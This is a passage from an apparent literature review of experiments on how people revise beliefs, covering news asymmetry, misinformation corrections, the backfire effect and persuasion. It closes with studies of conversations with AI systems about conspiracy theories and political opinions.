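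He found no asymmetry. The weights on blue and red balls lay between 1.02 and 1.16 in all three groups, and none differed significantly from 1. He also compared people who had the same prior and had seen one equally informative ball, which requires no model of updating, and none of the 45 comparisons was significant. Most individuals showed a difference near zero, so the averages did not hide a group of optimists and a group of pessimists who cancelled each other out.

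The lack of underinference is not very surprising, because each ball was correct with probability 0.625, just below the 0.64 at which Augenblick and colleagues found that people react about as much as they should. Barron also excluded the 18% of participants who most often changed their beliefs in the wrong direction, although his main results held when he included them.

Barron counted the economics experiments on whether people give more weight to good or bad news. Three found that good news weighs more (those by Eil and Rao, by Möbius and colleagues, and by Charness and Dave), three found that bad news weighs more, and five, including his own, found no asymmetry. He looked for a feature that would explain the differences, such as how the signals worked, how high people's priors were, or whether people had to form the prior themselves, but found none. Coutts, who ran one of the three experiments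 in which bad news weighed more, compared beliefs about oneself, about money and about neutral matters and found the same asymmetry in all of them. Hope cannot explain this asymmetry, because people had nothing to hope for in the neutral matters.

### Estimating a risk twice

Psychologists mostly agree that people give more weight to good news than to bad. Much of their evidence comes from a different task, which Sharot, Korn and Dolan's *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011) used with 19 people in a brain scanner. Each participant read the name of an adverse event, such as cancer or robbery, estimated their own chance of experiencing it, and then saw the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances. After doing this for 80 events, they estimated their own chances for all 80 again.

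The researchers counted the average as good news if it was lower than a participant's own estimate. In their illustration, someone who estimates their risk of cancer at 40% learns that the average is 30% and later says 31%. Someone who starts at 10% learns the same average and later says only 14%. The measure is thus close to an influence weight α.

Across the real trials, the slope relating the change to that distance was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad, and it was steeper for good news in all 19 participants. They remembered the two kinds of figure equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference. On half the trials, participants estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, which ruled out a simple preference for low numbers. In the most optimistic participants, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked unwelcome errors less closely, though 19 people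 is a small sample for comparing individuals.

### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this method is unsuitable for detecting bias. They used simulations to show the problem and found no evidence of bias in five experiments of their own.

The difficulty is that the average risk is not the person's own risk. A non-smoker who hears the average rate of lung disease should settle on something lower. Suppose that their habits halve the odds, so that

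own odds = 0.5 × average odds

and that they reason perfectly. The average turns out to be 30%, which means their own risk is 18%. What the task records depends on what they had previously believed the average to be.

| Believed average | Own risk, first estimate | Own risk, second estimate | How the task scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 18% | Bad news; moved a third of the way |
| 40% | 25% | 18% | Bad news; moved the wrong way |
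| 60% | 43% | 18% | Good news; moved twice the distance |

This person accepts every figure and applies it correctly, yet looks like an extreme optimist. Their final estimate is always below the average, so it falls short of the average when they started below it and overshoots when they started above it. In the middle row, the task misclassifies the news as bad, although the person has learned that the disease is rarer than they thought.

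A smoker whose risk is double the average would show the opposite pattern and look pessimistic. If equal numbers of people were above and below the average, the errors would roughly cancel. But many risks are concentrated in a minority. If a tenth of people have a 55% chance of some misfortune and everyone else has a 5% chance, the average is 10% and nine people in ten are below it.

Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias* pointed out that the same reasoning gives a testable prediction that people should appear pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Most people have a below-average chance of these events too, so those who raise a low estimate but stop short of the average are counted as resisting good news. Shah and colleagues reported this apparent pessimism.

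Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot had already dealt with part of the problem in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), where they asked people about risks in the population as well as their own. People's priors could account for the asymmetry in their beliefs about the population. The asymmetry about their own risk remained under different definitions of good news. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), their direct reply to Shah and colleagues, Garrett and Sharot said that their critics' methods were flawed and reported three further tests. They found that people were closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad. They also found optimistic updating for pleasant events, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues had reported.

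Neutral events offer another check, because an asymmetry there would point to a fault in the task. Burton and colleagues reported one in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate it. That supports Sharot's side, though the non-smoker problem remains. The task does not establish how a participant's risk differs from the average, so it does not show what they ought to conclude. A modeller who copied 0.72 and 0.33 into a simulation would be treating the whole difference between them as bias.

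### The pandemic and climate change

The asymmetry may also depend on when people are tested. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, researchers compared 58 people who did the risk task outside the pandemic with 65 who did it during it. The good-news asymmetry was present in the first group but faded in the second. The groups were made up of different people, and those tested during the pandemic also made different first estimates and were more confident about the average rates, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

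In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) adapted the task to climate risks. Participants estimated how likely each of 20 harmful consequences was, read the current scientific projection, and estimated again. This version is less open to the non-smoker objection because a person's estimate and the projection concern the same event. The researchers divided each change in estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the projection, so that large initial errors would not count for more.

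A sample of 109 people showed no asymmetry between good and bad news, though slightly more participants gave greater weight to bad news (48%) than to good (43%). A sample of 604 people showed a small asymmetry. Good news weighed more for 47%, bad news weighed more for 33%, and 20% treated both alike. The average difference was 0.16 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably with 109 people. The asymmetry shrank during the second half of the task, even among participants who had watched a clip from a film about football between the two halves instead of a video about climate change.

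If that result is typical, people give slightly more weight to good news than to bad about matters outside themselves. The participants were mostly young, educated German women, who may not be typical. Those who favoured good news reported somewhat less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, but this tendency explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in later behaviour than earlier behaviour explained alone.

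### Confidence in day-old beliefs

People have held views about their own intelligence or looks for years. Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, wanted to observe beliefs as they formed, so they chose abilities that hardly anyone has thought about, such as guessing the height of buildings or the weight of animals. Before each of 20 guesses in a category, participants predicted how they would rank against earlier students. They then saw an invented result, such as "better than 75%". In one category, 70% of the results were better than the participant expected, and in another 70% were worse. Participants also watched another person receive the same kind of feedback.

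The 99 participants returned up to a day later, and the researchers reversed the feedback without telling them. Categories that had brought mostly pleasant surprises now brought mostly unpleasant ones. The researchers estimated a learning rate for each session. It works like α in the averaging rule, with the feedback in place of the opinion heard. Learning rates fell by about 0.16 on average from the first session to the second. Participants who started the second session more confident tended to have lower learning rates in it. The rank correlation was −0.27 for beliefs about themselves and −0.22 for beliefs about the other person, so confidence explained only a small part of the difference between people. Confidence hardly dropped, despite a whole session of contrary feedback.

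Part of this slowing is reasonable. Someone who estimates a fixed ability by averaging all their results should move a third of the way toward the third result and a twenty-first of the way toward the twenty-first. The feedback was invented, so there is no correct learning rate to compare with the participants'. Every category was also reversed on the second day, which makes it hard to separate resistance to contrary evidence from a general loss of interest in a repeated task.

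These people gave more weight to bad news than to good news when first forming beliefs about themselves, but slightly more weight to good news when forming beliefs about the other person. The lower a person's initial expectation of their own ability, the more extra weight they gave to bad news (a correlation of 0.23). This suggests that people may favour news that fits what they expect, which for many people is flattering. That would explain why experiments have found asymmetries in different directions, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Barron notes that neither Eil and Rao nor Möbius and colleagues found that priors biased updating in this way.

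### Whether responsiveness is a personal trait

Opinion models can give each agent its own parameter for how readily it changes its opinion. This makes sense only if people who are slow to revise one belief are also slow to revise others. Buser and colleagues tested this by comparing each student's revisions with the average revision of others who had the same prior and had seen the same colour of ball. Students who revised less than average on one task tended to do so on the others, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.37. Favouring good news on one task hardly predicted favouring it on another, with correlations from −0.04 to 0.15.

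Those figures are modest partly because six revisions make a noisy measurement. The Spearman–Brown formula for combining repeated measurements implies that, when each student's results are averaged over all three tasks, roughly half of the variation between students in underinference is stable, compared with less than a fifth for the asymmetry. The tasks took place in one session of about 70 minutes, so the correlations cannot show whether the trait lasts for months. Buser and colleagues cite Ambuehl and Li, who found that individuals also underinfer consistently across neutral tasks.

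Students who were one standard deviation slower than average to revise their beliefs ended about 10 percentage points lower after seeing five black balls and one red, and about 10 points higher after seeing five red balls and one black. Women revised less than men on average.

General optimism seems to be a poor predictor of how much people favour good news. Sharot and colleagues divided their 19 participants into high and low optimists and found a link between optimism and favouring good news in their brain activity. *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports experiments that used the full range of optimism scores. The scores did not predict how people revised beliefs about themselves in any of the three experiments.

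The evidence therefore gives some support for assigning each simulated person their own degree of underinference, but little for assigning each a fixed personal bias towards good news. The degree of underinference should probably also change over a simulated lifetime, given how far learning rates fell within a day in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues.

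## Experiments that correct or withdraw information

A red chip drawn from one of the 70–30 bags should raise a person's confidence that the bag is mostly red from 50% to 70%. If the experimenter then admits that the draw was rigged and carried no information, that confidence should return to 50%. To test whether people can make this correction, some researchers have given them false information, withdrawn it and measured how much of its effect remained. Others have presented evidence against something people already believed, often about politics, to see whether they accepted it, discounted it or became more confident in their original belief.

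### Invented test scores

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers, then explained that the scores were invented and assigned at random. Although participants understood and accepted this, those told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly.

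Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after the information behind it has been withdrawn. Self-flattery is a poor explanation, because participants who were told they had failed kept their low opinion of themselves. In the second experiment, observers who watched a participant receive a score and then overheard the researchers withdraw it also kept their first impression of the participant's ability.

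Ross and his co-authors thought the false beliefs persisted because people explain their results to themselves. Someone who hears that she is good at spotting real notes might recall a friend who was once depressed and decide that the friendship taught her something. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has this explanation, which seems to support a high opinion of her ability. Some participants received a longer debriefing that described this process, and it generally removed their mistaken beliefs about themselves. Psychologists who deceive participants therefore cannot assume that a simple announcement afterwards undoes the effects of the deception.

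The task was well suited to producing the effect, because people have little prior knowledge of their skill at judging suicide notes, so an invented score could influence them strongly. The participants had also just learned that the experimenter had lied to them, which might have made them doubt the correction too. But the effect also occurs with beliefs that are not about oneself. Craig Anderson, working with Ross, led some people to believe that firefighters who like taking risks do their job better than cautious ones, and others to believe the opposite. Participants still tended to believe what they had heard after the researchers told them that it was invented.

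### A warehouse fire

In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied corrections to a news story by having participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that flammable materials had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When participants then answered questions about the fire, including what might have caused it, many still relied on the flammable materials in their answers. This is the continued influence effect, which psychologists still study with the same story. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) defines it broadly enough to include effects on memory, reasoning and decisions.

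Measuring the effect properly takes three groups: people who never read the false report, people who read it without a correction, and people who read both. If the corrected group relies on the false report less than the uncorrected group, the correction works. If the corrected group still relies on it more than people who never read it, the correction is incomplete. The two comparisons can be combined into one number:

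remaining influence = (corrected − never misled) / (uncorrected − never misled)

Suppose 10% of people who never read about flammable materials suspect them, compared with 70% of those who read only the report and 28% of those who read both the report and its correction. The report's remaining influence is (28 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 0.3, so the correction removed 70% of its effect. The remaining influence would be 0 for someone who reasons by Bayes' rule and fully trusts the correction. It would be higher for someone with reason to doubt the correction, so a small remainder is not necessarily a mistake.

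According to *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, people who read misinformation and its correction typically end up less accurate, or with different attitudes, than a control group that never read the misinformation. The size of this remaining effect depends on the material. *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants formed an impression of a person after reading one damaging false claim. The claim strongly affected their opinions at first. After a retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect and two found none, and pooling the three gave no clear answer on whether an effect remained.

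### Gaps in the story and failures of memory

One of the two main explanations for the continued influence effect is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. A reader who learns that the closet was empty no longer knows why the fire started. When asked, they can say that they do not know or give the only cause they have heard of. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, such as arson, and Johnson and Seifert found that it did. This explanation may also help explain why the effect was weak in the experiments about a person's reputation, since a story about someone still makes sense without one bad deed.

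The other explanation is that a correction does not erase the false claim, so both remain in memory and compete when a person tries to recall what happened. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes how people can find a claim familiar without remembering where they read it or whether someone later withdrew it. Repetition makes a claim more familiar and also increases the continued influence effect.

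The gap explanation predicts an effect immediately after reading, while the memory explanation predicts that the effect grows as people forget the correction. Both could be right, but memory failure cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who rely on the withdrawn cause can recall that it was withdrawn.

The memory explanation raises the question of whether fact-checkers should repeat a false claim when they correct it. Repetition makes the claim more familiar, which could do harm, but it could also link the claim to its correction, so that people remember them together. The theory of knowledge revision, which *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises, suggests that repetition can help, because it holds that old and new information become connected when both are active in the mind at the same time. *Misinformation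 reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) also supports this possibility, reporting that reminding people of the misinformation improved their memory for the correction and led them to revise their beliefs more.

### Two studies of the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports an experiment on people who already had strong opinions, unlike the participants in the fire experiments, who had no opinion about the warehouse beforehand. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The researchers varied which study used which method, so that neither conclusion always came with the better one.

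Participants rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. They used the same scale to report how their attitude to the death penalty had changed since the start.

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence | Reported change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 | −1.7 |

Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, which is called biased assimilation. Each side also reported that the same mixed evidence had strengthened its opinion, which is called attitude polarization.

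Participants first saw a card with only a study's result. At that stage both sides reported moving in the same direction, towards the death penalty after a result in its favour and away from it after a result against it. Their reports diverged once they had read the details of the methods and the criticisms, which gave them material for arguments.

Biased assimilation is easy to reproduce. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found it in four studies using essays on two controversial issues, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) calls it well established. Attitude polarization has been harder to reproduce, because the result depends on how researchers measure attitude change.

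### Asking whether people changed their minds

Lord and his co-authors asked participants how much their opinions had changed, instead of asking for their opinions again at the end and comparing the two answers. To answer, people have to remember what they thought earlier and compare it with what they think now. Someone who has just praised one study and criticised the other may reasonably infer that their opinion has grown stronger, even if it has not.

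Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used both measures with 662 students. They rated whether violent video games increase aggression on a scale from −5 to 5, before and after reading summaries of one invented study that found an effect and one that did not. They also said whether their belief had changed. Students who had believed in the effect reported becoming slightly more convinced of it (+0.12), while sceptics reported becoming less convinced (−0.20). But the gap between the two groups' actual ratings shrank by about a fifth, as the believers' average fell from 2.42 to 2.02 and the sceptics' rose from −0.97 to −0.65. How differently a student judged the two studies was related to the change they reported, but not significantly to the change in their ratings.

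The shrinking gap is not good evidence that mixed evidence brings people together. A student whose first answer happened to be higher than usual will tend to give a lower second answer, even without reading anything in between. Sorting people into camps by their first answer therefore tends to make the camps move closer together. Greitemeyer had no group that read nothing, so this movement cannot be separated from the effect of the summaries. It could also hide a small real polarization, so the result is evidence only against a large one.

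Other direct measurements gave similar results. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes a moderate opinion extreme, but not often. They distinguished this from cases where people start with no opinion and form a moderate one, which can also look like polarization.

### Random amounts of evidence

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death penalty experiment online and added the comparison groups it had lacked. Participants who read one study on each side gave almost the same pattern of answers as the Stanford students, including the reported polarization. Other participants were randomly assigned to read two studies on the same side, or one or two that found no clear result. According to a later *Errata*, 686 people took part.

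Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much each report changed people's opinions. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 1 to 7, in participants' belief that the death penalty reduces crime.

| | Each report that it reduces crime | Each report that it increases crime |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Opponents | +0.31 | −0.20 |

All four changes are in the direction of the evidence, and replacing two reports on one side with two on the other moved both groups by about one point. Biased processing should produce larger changes after agreeable reports, but both groups changed more after disagreeable ones. Supporters began near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, so neither had much room to become more extreme, and the difference is not evidence that people prefer to be contradicted. The results do show that people can rate a study as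 unconvincing and still shift toward its conclusion.

Attitudes to the death penalty changed less than beliefs about its effects. Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and neither of the two estimates behind the opponents' figure was statistically significant. This makes sense, because many people oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to deterrence. A modeller who used figures from experiments on factual beliefs to simulate political attitudes would therefore overstate how far those attitudes move.

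An experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 participants, gave similar results. Compared with people who watched one video on each side, opponents of an increase raised the wage they preferred by $0.60 after two videos in favour and lowered it by $0.70 after two videos against. Supporters changed more, raising it by $1.40 and lowering it by $1.70. A third experiment, with 2,122 Americans, took place shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when people should have been especially likely to resist evidence on gun control. About two-thirds of the participants read evidence for or against gun control, and the rest read none. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction the information supported, and 11 were statistically significant.

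These are averages, and Guess and Coppock point out that an average cannot rule out a minority who moved the other way. They also note that their participants had to read what they were given. People who choose their own news can avoid unwelcome evidence, so an experiment may miss much of the resistance in everyday life.

### Corrections that strengthened a false belief

The backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. It became famous through a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In one experiment, 130 students at an American university read a news article in which President George W. Bush defended the war in Iraq. Some read a version that also described an official report concluding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Another experiment corrected the claim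 that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. The table gives the percentage of students who agreed with each false claim.

| Claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, corrected | Others, no correction | Others, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

The differences among conservatives are large, but they come from only 33 conservative students in the Iraq experiment and 60 in the tax experiment. Nyhan and Reifler also reported tests that did not show the effect. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research did not significantly reduce liberals' belief in it, but did not strengthen it either. When the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment a few months later with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that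 Iraq had the weapons.

The wording of the questions may explain this reversal between the two Iraq experiments. The first question asked whether Iraq had weapons "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American forces arrived. A conservative who had just read that there were no stockpiles could agree with this statement as an explanation of the report. The second question left out the clause about hiding or destroying them. Nyhan and Reifler mentioned wording as one possible cause, along with changes in the political debate between the two experiments.

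Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarized issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an earlier version with 8,100 people and 36 topics. In that version, only a correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and the effect depended on how the researchers phrased it.

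Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed research on the backfire effect in 2020 and found many failures to replicate it. Backfire on political issues had appeared only in subgroups, such as conservatives, and the subgroups differed between studies. Ideology also seems to explain little about who resists evidence in general. Researchers who disagreed about how ideology relates to rigid beliefs jointly ran two American studies with 6,181 people and found that conservatism was only weakly associated with revising beliefs less in response to evidence.

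In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan himself wrote that later research and media coverage had exaggerated the effect, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. This does not show how long the improvement lasts.

### How noisy answers imitate backfire

Many apparent reversals may come from imprecise questions. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers compare each person's answers before and after the correction, about 42% of people will seem to believe the claim more strongly. Averaging four questions with independent errors reduces this to about 34%.

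Random errors largely cancel out in the average of a large group, but they may not in a group of 33. Researchers who test several claims and several subgroups will also find some reversals by chance. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) therefore used several questions to measure each belief in an attempted replication of a study in which corrections about vaccines had backfired, and it did not find the effect. Measurement error is also a problem for opinion modellers who estimate rules from individuals' answers, because it can look like a tendency to move away from what one has heard.

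The vaccine experiment tested a different kind of backfire, in which people misremember a myth as a fact because the correction repeated it. This effect follows from the memory explanation of continued influence, and the idea led to widespread advice that fact-checkers should avoid repeating false claims. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished manuscript, in which people misremembered many of the myths in a flu vaccine flyer as facts thirty minutes after reading the flyer. Later studies have failed to replicate the effect.

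### Violent games and the people who play them

The best recent evidence for a reversal comes from people given information that criticised their own habits. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, noted that earlier experiments with one-sided evidence had mostly used topics in which participants had little personal stake. One, on acupuncture, had excluded people who had recently had the treatment. Seetahul and Greitemeyer also thought that participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, because they answered the same direct question before and after the reading.

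To avoid this, they measured beliefs indirectly. Participants read six descriptions of a typical player, which gave the player's aggressiveness before a game, how violent the game was and how long the player spent on it. They then estimated the player's aggressiveness after the game. The researchers calculated how steeply each participant's estimates rose with exposure to violence, and used this slope as a measure of the participant's belief that violent games cause aggression. Participants then read summaries of real studies, which either all found that the games increase aggression or all found no effect, and gave new estimates.

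The first of two experiments had 788 participants. Among those who read that the games are harmful, people who seldom played became more convinced of it, moderate players did not change reliably, and the heaviest players came to believe that the games make people less aggressive. The researchers estimated that 22% of people who never played the games moved away from the message, compared with 81% of those with the highest possible exposure score. The same overall pattern appeared in the second experiment, and the researchers had registered in advance their prediction that heavy players would be harder to convince.

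The measure was noisy, with a correlation of only 0.11 between participants' slopes before and after reading. But noise alone does not explain why heavy players moved away from the claim of harm, since those who read that the games have no effect hardly changed. The size of the reversal is less certain. The researchers fitted a straight line relating exposure to belief change, and it showed a reversal only at exposure scores of 16 or more out of 21, well above the average of 6.6. If the true relationship levelled off at no change, a straight line could still fall below zero at high scores. A replication by other researchers that recruited many heavy players would settle this.

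### Which effects a model should include

Incomplete correction has the strongest support of the effects that change what people believe. It occurs with both invented scores and news stories, and explaining the error or supplying another cause can reduce it, as the proposed mechanisms predict. Biased assimilation is just as easy to reproduce, but it concerns how people judge evidence. The opinions of supporters and opponents who have to read the evidence usually move in the same direction, so biased assimilation is little reason to program agents whose opinions diverge after every mixed message.

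The evidence for a general backfire effect is weak, so a modeller should not assume that contrary facts repel people in general. At most, a model could let a small group, those for whom a message is an accusation, move away from the message's position. None of these experiments tests whether people move away from an opinion because they dislike the person who holds it. Testing that requires a design in which the source is another person.

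## Persuasion experiments, panel surveys and forecasting records

Most of the experiments on corrections measured opinions within minutes of a message, and on average people moved in the direction of the evidence. Simulations of public opinion cover months or years, so modelers also need to know how much of that movement lasts. Political scientists have studied this by asking participants the same question again days or months later. Longer records come from panel surveys, in which the same people are interviewed every few years, and from forecasters who revise their predictions professionally or in competitions.

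### Opposed readers of the same argument

Alexander Coppock, the political scientist who ran the death penalty and minimum wage experiments with Andrew Guess, generalizes their result in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021). He argues that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to the same argument in the same direction and by about the same amount. He says the strong form of this claim, that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. He defends a weaker form, in which groups may move by somewhat different amounts but no group moves away from the information.

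His main illustration is an experiment on tax policy that he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. The participants were 860 Americans recruited online and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. Some of them, chosen at random, read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a single income tax rate of 14.5%. The others read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The table shows how much the article raised support, with standard errors in brackets.

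| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

All four changes are toward the article's position. But the online Republicans moved twice as far as the online Democrats, and the difference of 0.59 is more than two standard errors. Republicans already favoured the flat tax by over a point more than Democrats, so the article persuaded both parties and widened the gap between them. Among the professionals, the Democrats' change is too small to distinguish from zero.

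Republicans may have responded more strongly partly because the article mentions its author's party. Coppock separates arguments from what he calls group cues, which tell people who supports a policy. When survey participants learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican participants usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less favourable. His claim applies only to arguments and facts, although real political messages usually combine these with group cues.

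Persuasion experiments usually find small effects. Coppock estimates that reading an opinion piece or seeing an advertisement typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, though the exact figure depends on the question. In Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment, about 93% of those who had favoured stricter laws still did so if they read no evidence. Reading evidence against gun control lowered this by about eight points, but hardly changed either side's answers about specific gun policies.

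Under the averaging rule, groups that start with different beliefs do not move in parallel. Suppose one group is 80% sure of a claim and another is 20% sure, and both hear someone who is certain of it. With an influence weight α of 0.1, the first group moves 2 points and the second moves 8. Bayes' rule moves them by more similar amounts, because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 takes the first group from 80% to 86% and the second from 20% to 27%. Neither rule explains why the online Democrats, who had more room to move, moved less than the Republicans.

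At least one study reports an exception to movement in the same direction. *Confronting core issues* asked participants which political positions mattered most to them, then used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write arguments against those positions. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. As with the backfire effect, the reversal seems to depend on more than the facts in the message.

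### Individuals behind the average

An average effect can hide a minority whose views moved against the information they received. If information backfires for some people and persuades others, answers should become more spread out, so Guess and Coppock compared the spread of answers between groups. The spread did not differ in the gun control experiment. In the minimum wage experiment, the standard deviation of people's preferred wage was $2.77 after two neutral videos, $4.28 after one pair of opposing videos, and between $2.94 and $3.32 after the other three opposing pairs. One wide spread out of four is weak evidence of polarization, and it could also arise if everyone moved in the expected direction by different amounts.

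Guess and Coppock also used a machine-learning method to predict each participant's response from their characteristics, and reported that 93% would respond positively to positive information. The *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* notes that the 93% figure came from a single run of a method with a random component, and that ten new runs gave between 97.7% and 99.6%. These are predictions for types of people, so they cannot identify someone who resists for reasons the survey did not measure.

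A survey about food poisoning shows individual responses more directly. In *Dinner with Bayes*, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2018) asked 987 French consumers to imagine getting a foodborne illness in the next year and estimate the chance that fish would be the cause. They then told participants that fish accounts for about 16% of cases, described how the average consumer eats and prepares fish, and asked for a new estimate.

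Their basic model is the averaging rule with a Bayesian justification. The new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the 16%, each weighted by how informative the person considers it, so α is the share of the total information that the person attributes to the new figure. Because the researchers had asked about habits, they could also allow for people with good reason to settle on a figure other than 16%, such as a higher one for someone who eats more raw fish than average. This deals with the problem of the non-smoker who hears the average rate of lung disease.

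Rheinberger and Hammitt found that some people moved most of the way to the population figure, some moved modestly towards it, some ignored it, and the rest moved in ways that the information could not justify. The last two groups made up about a quarter of participants and tended to be older, less educated and less comfortable with numbers. Ignoring the figure is not always an error, because a person may have grounds to think it does not apply to them. But a model in which every agent has the same α would not describe how this quarter of the sample responded.

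### Conversations with AI systems

A newspaper article cannot answer a reader's objections, so a small effect might be due to a weak method of persuasion rather than stubborn readers. Researchers can now test this with large language models, which can argue with thousands of participants individually.

The best-known experiment concerns conspiracy theories, beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person evidence chosen for them. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. On the study's scale from 0 to 100, a 20% reduction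 takes a person from 80 to 64. If the AI's position is taken as 0, α is 0.2.

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. In their summary, they still report a reduction of about 20%. Only the first experiment had follow-up surveys, after ten days and two months, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the smaller sample. Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist known for the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments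 (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The evidence in the conversations seems to matter more than the novelty of talking to an AI. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to beliefs that are centuries old.

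People can also be talked into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories, and both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs. Large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguments for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. So people who change their minds after hearing good evidence are not necessarily good judges of evidence.

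Political opinions move by similar amounts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The average effect, compared with people who had no such conversation, was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the statement.

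The averaging rule, unlike parallel persuasion, predicts that difference, though people who already agree also have less room to move up the scale. The tax article showed the opposite pattern, so experiments do not yet establish how the size of a shift depends on the distance between a person and a message.

Talking to the model GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written (about 10 points against 7). Tailoring the arguments to what the AI knew about a person added less than half a point. The most persuasive strategy was to give people many facts, and across strategies each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

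Claims did not have to be true to persuade. In later experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the proportion of false claims in a conversation and whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

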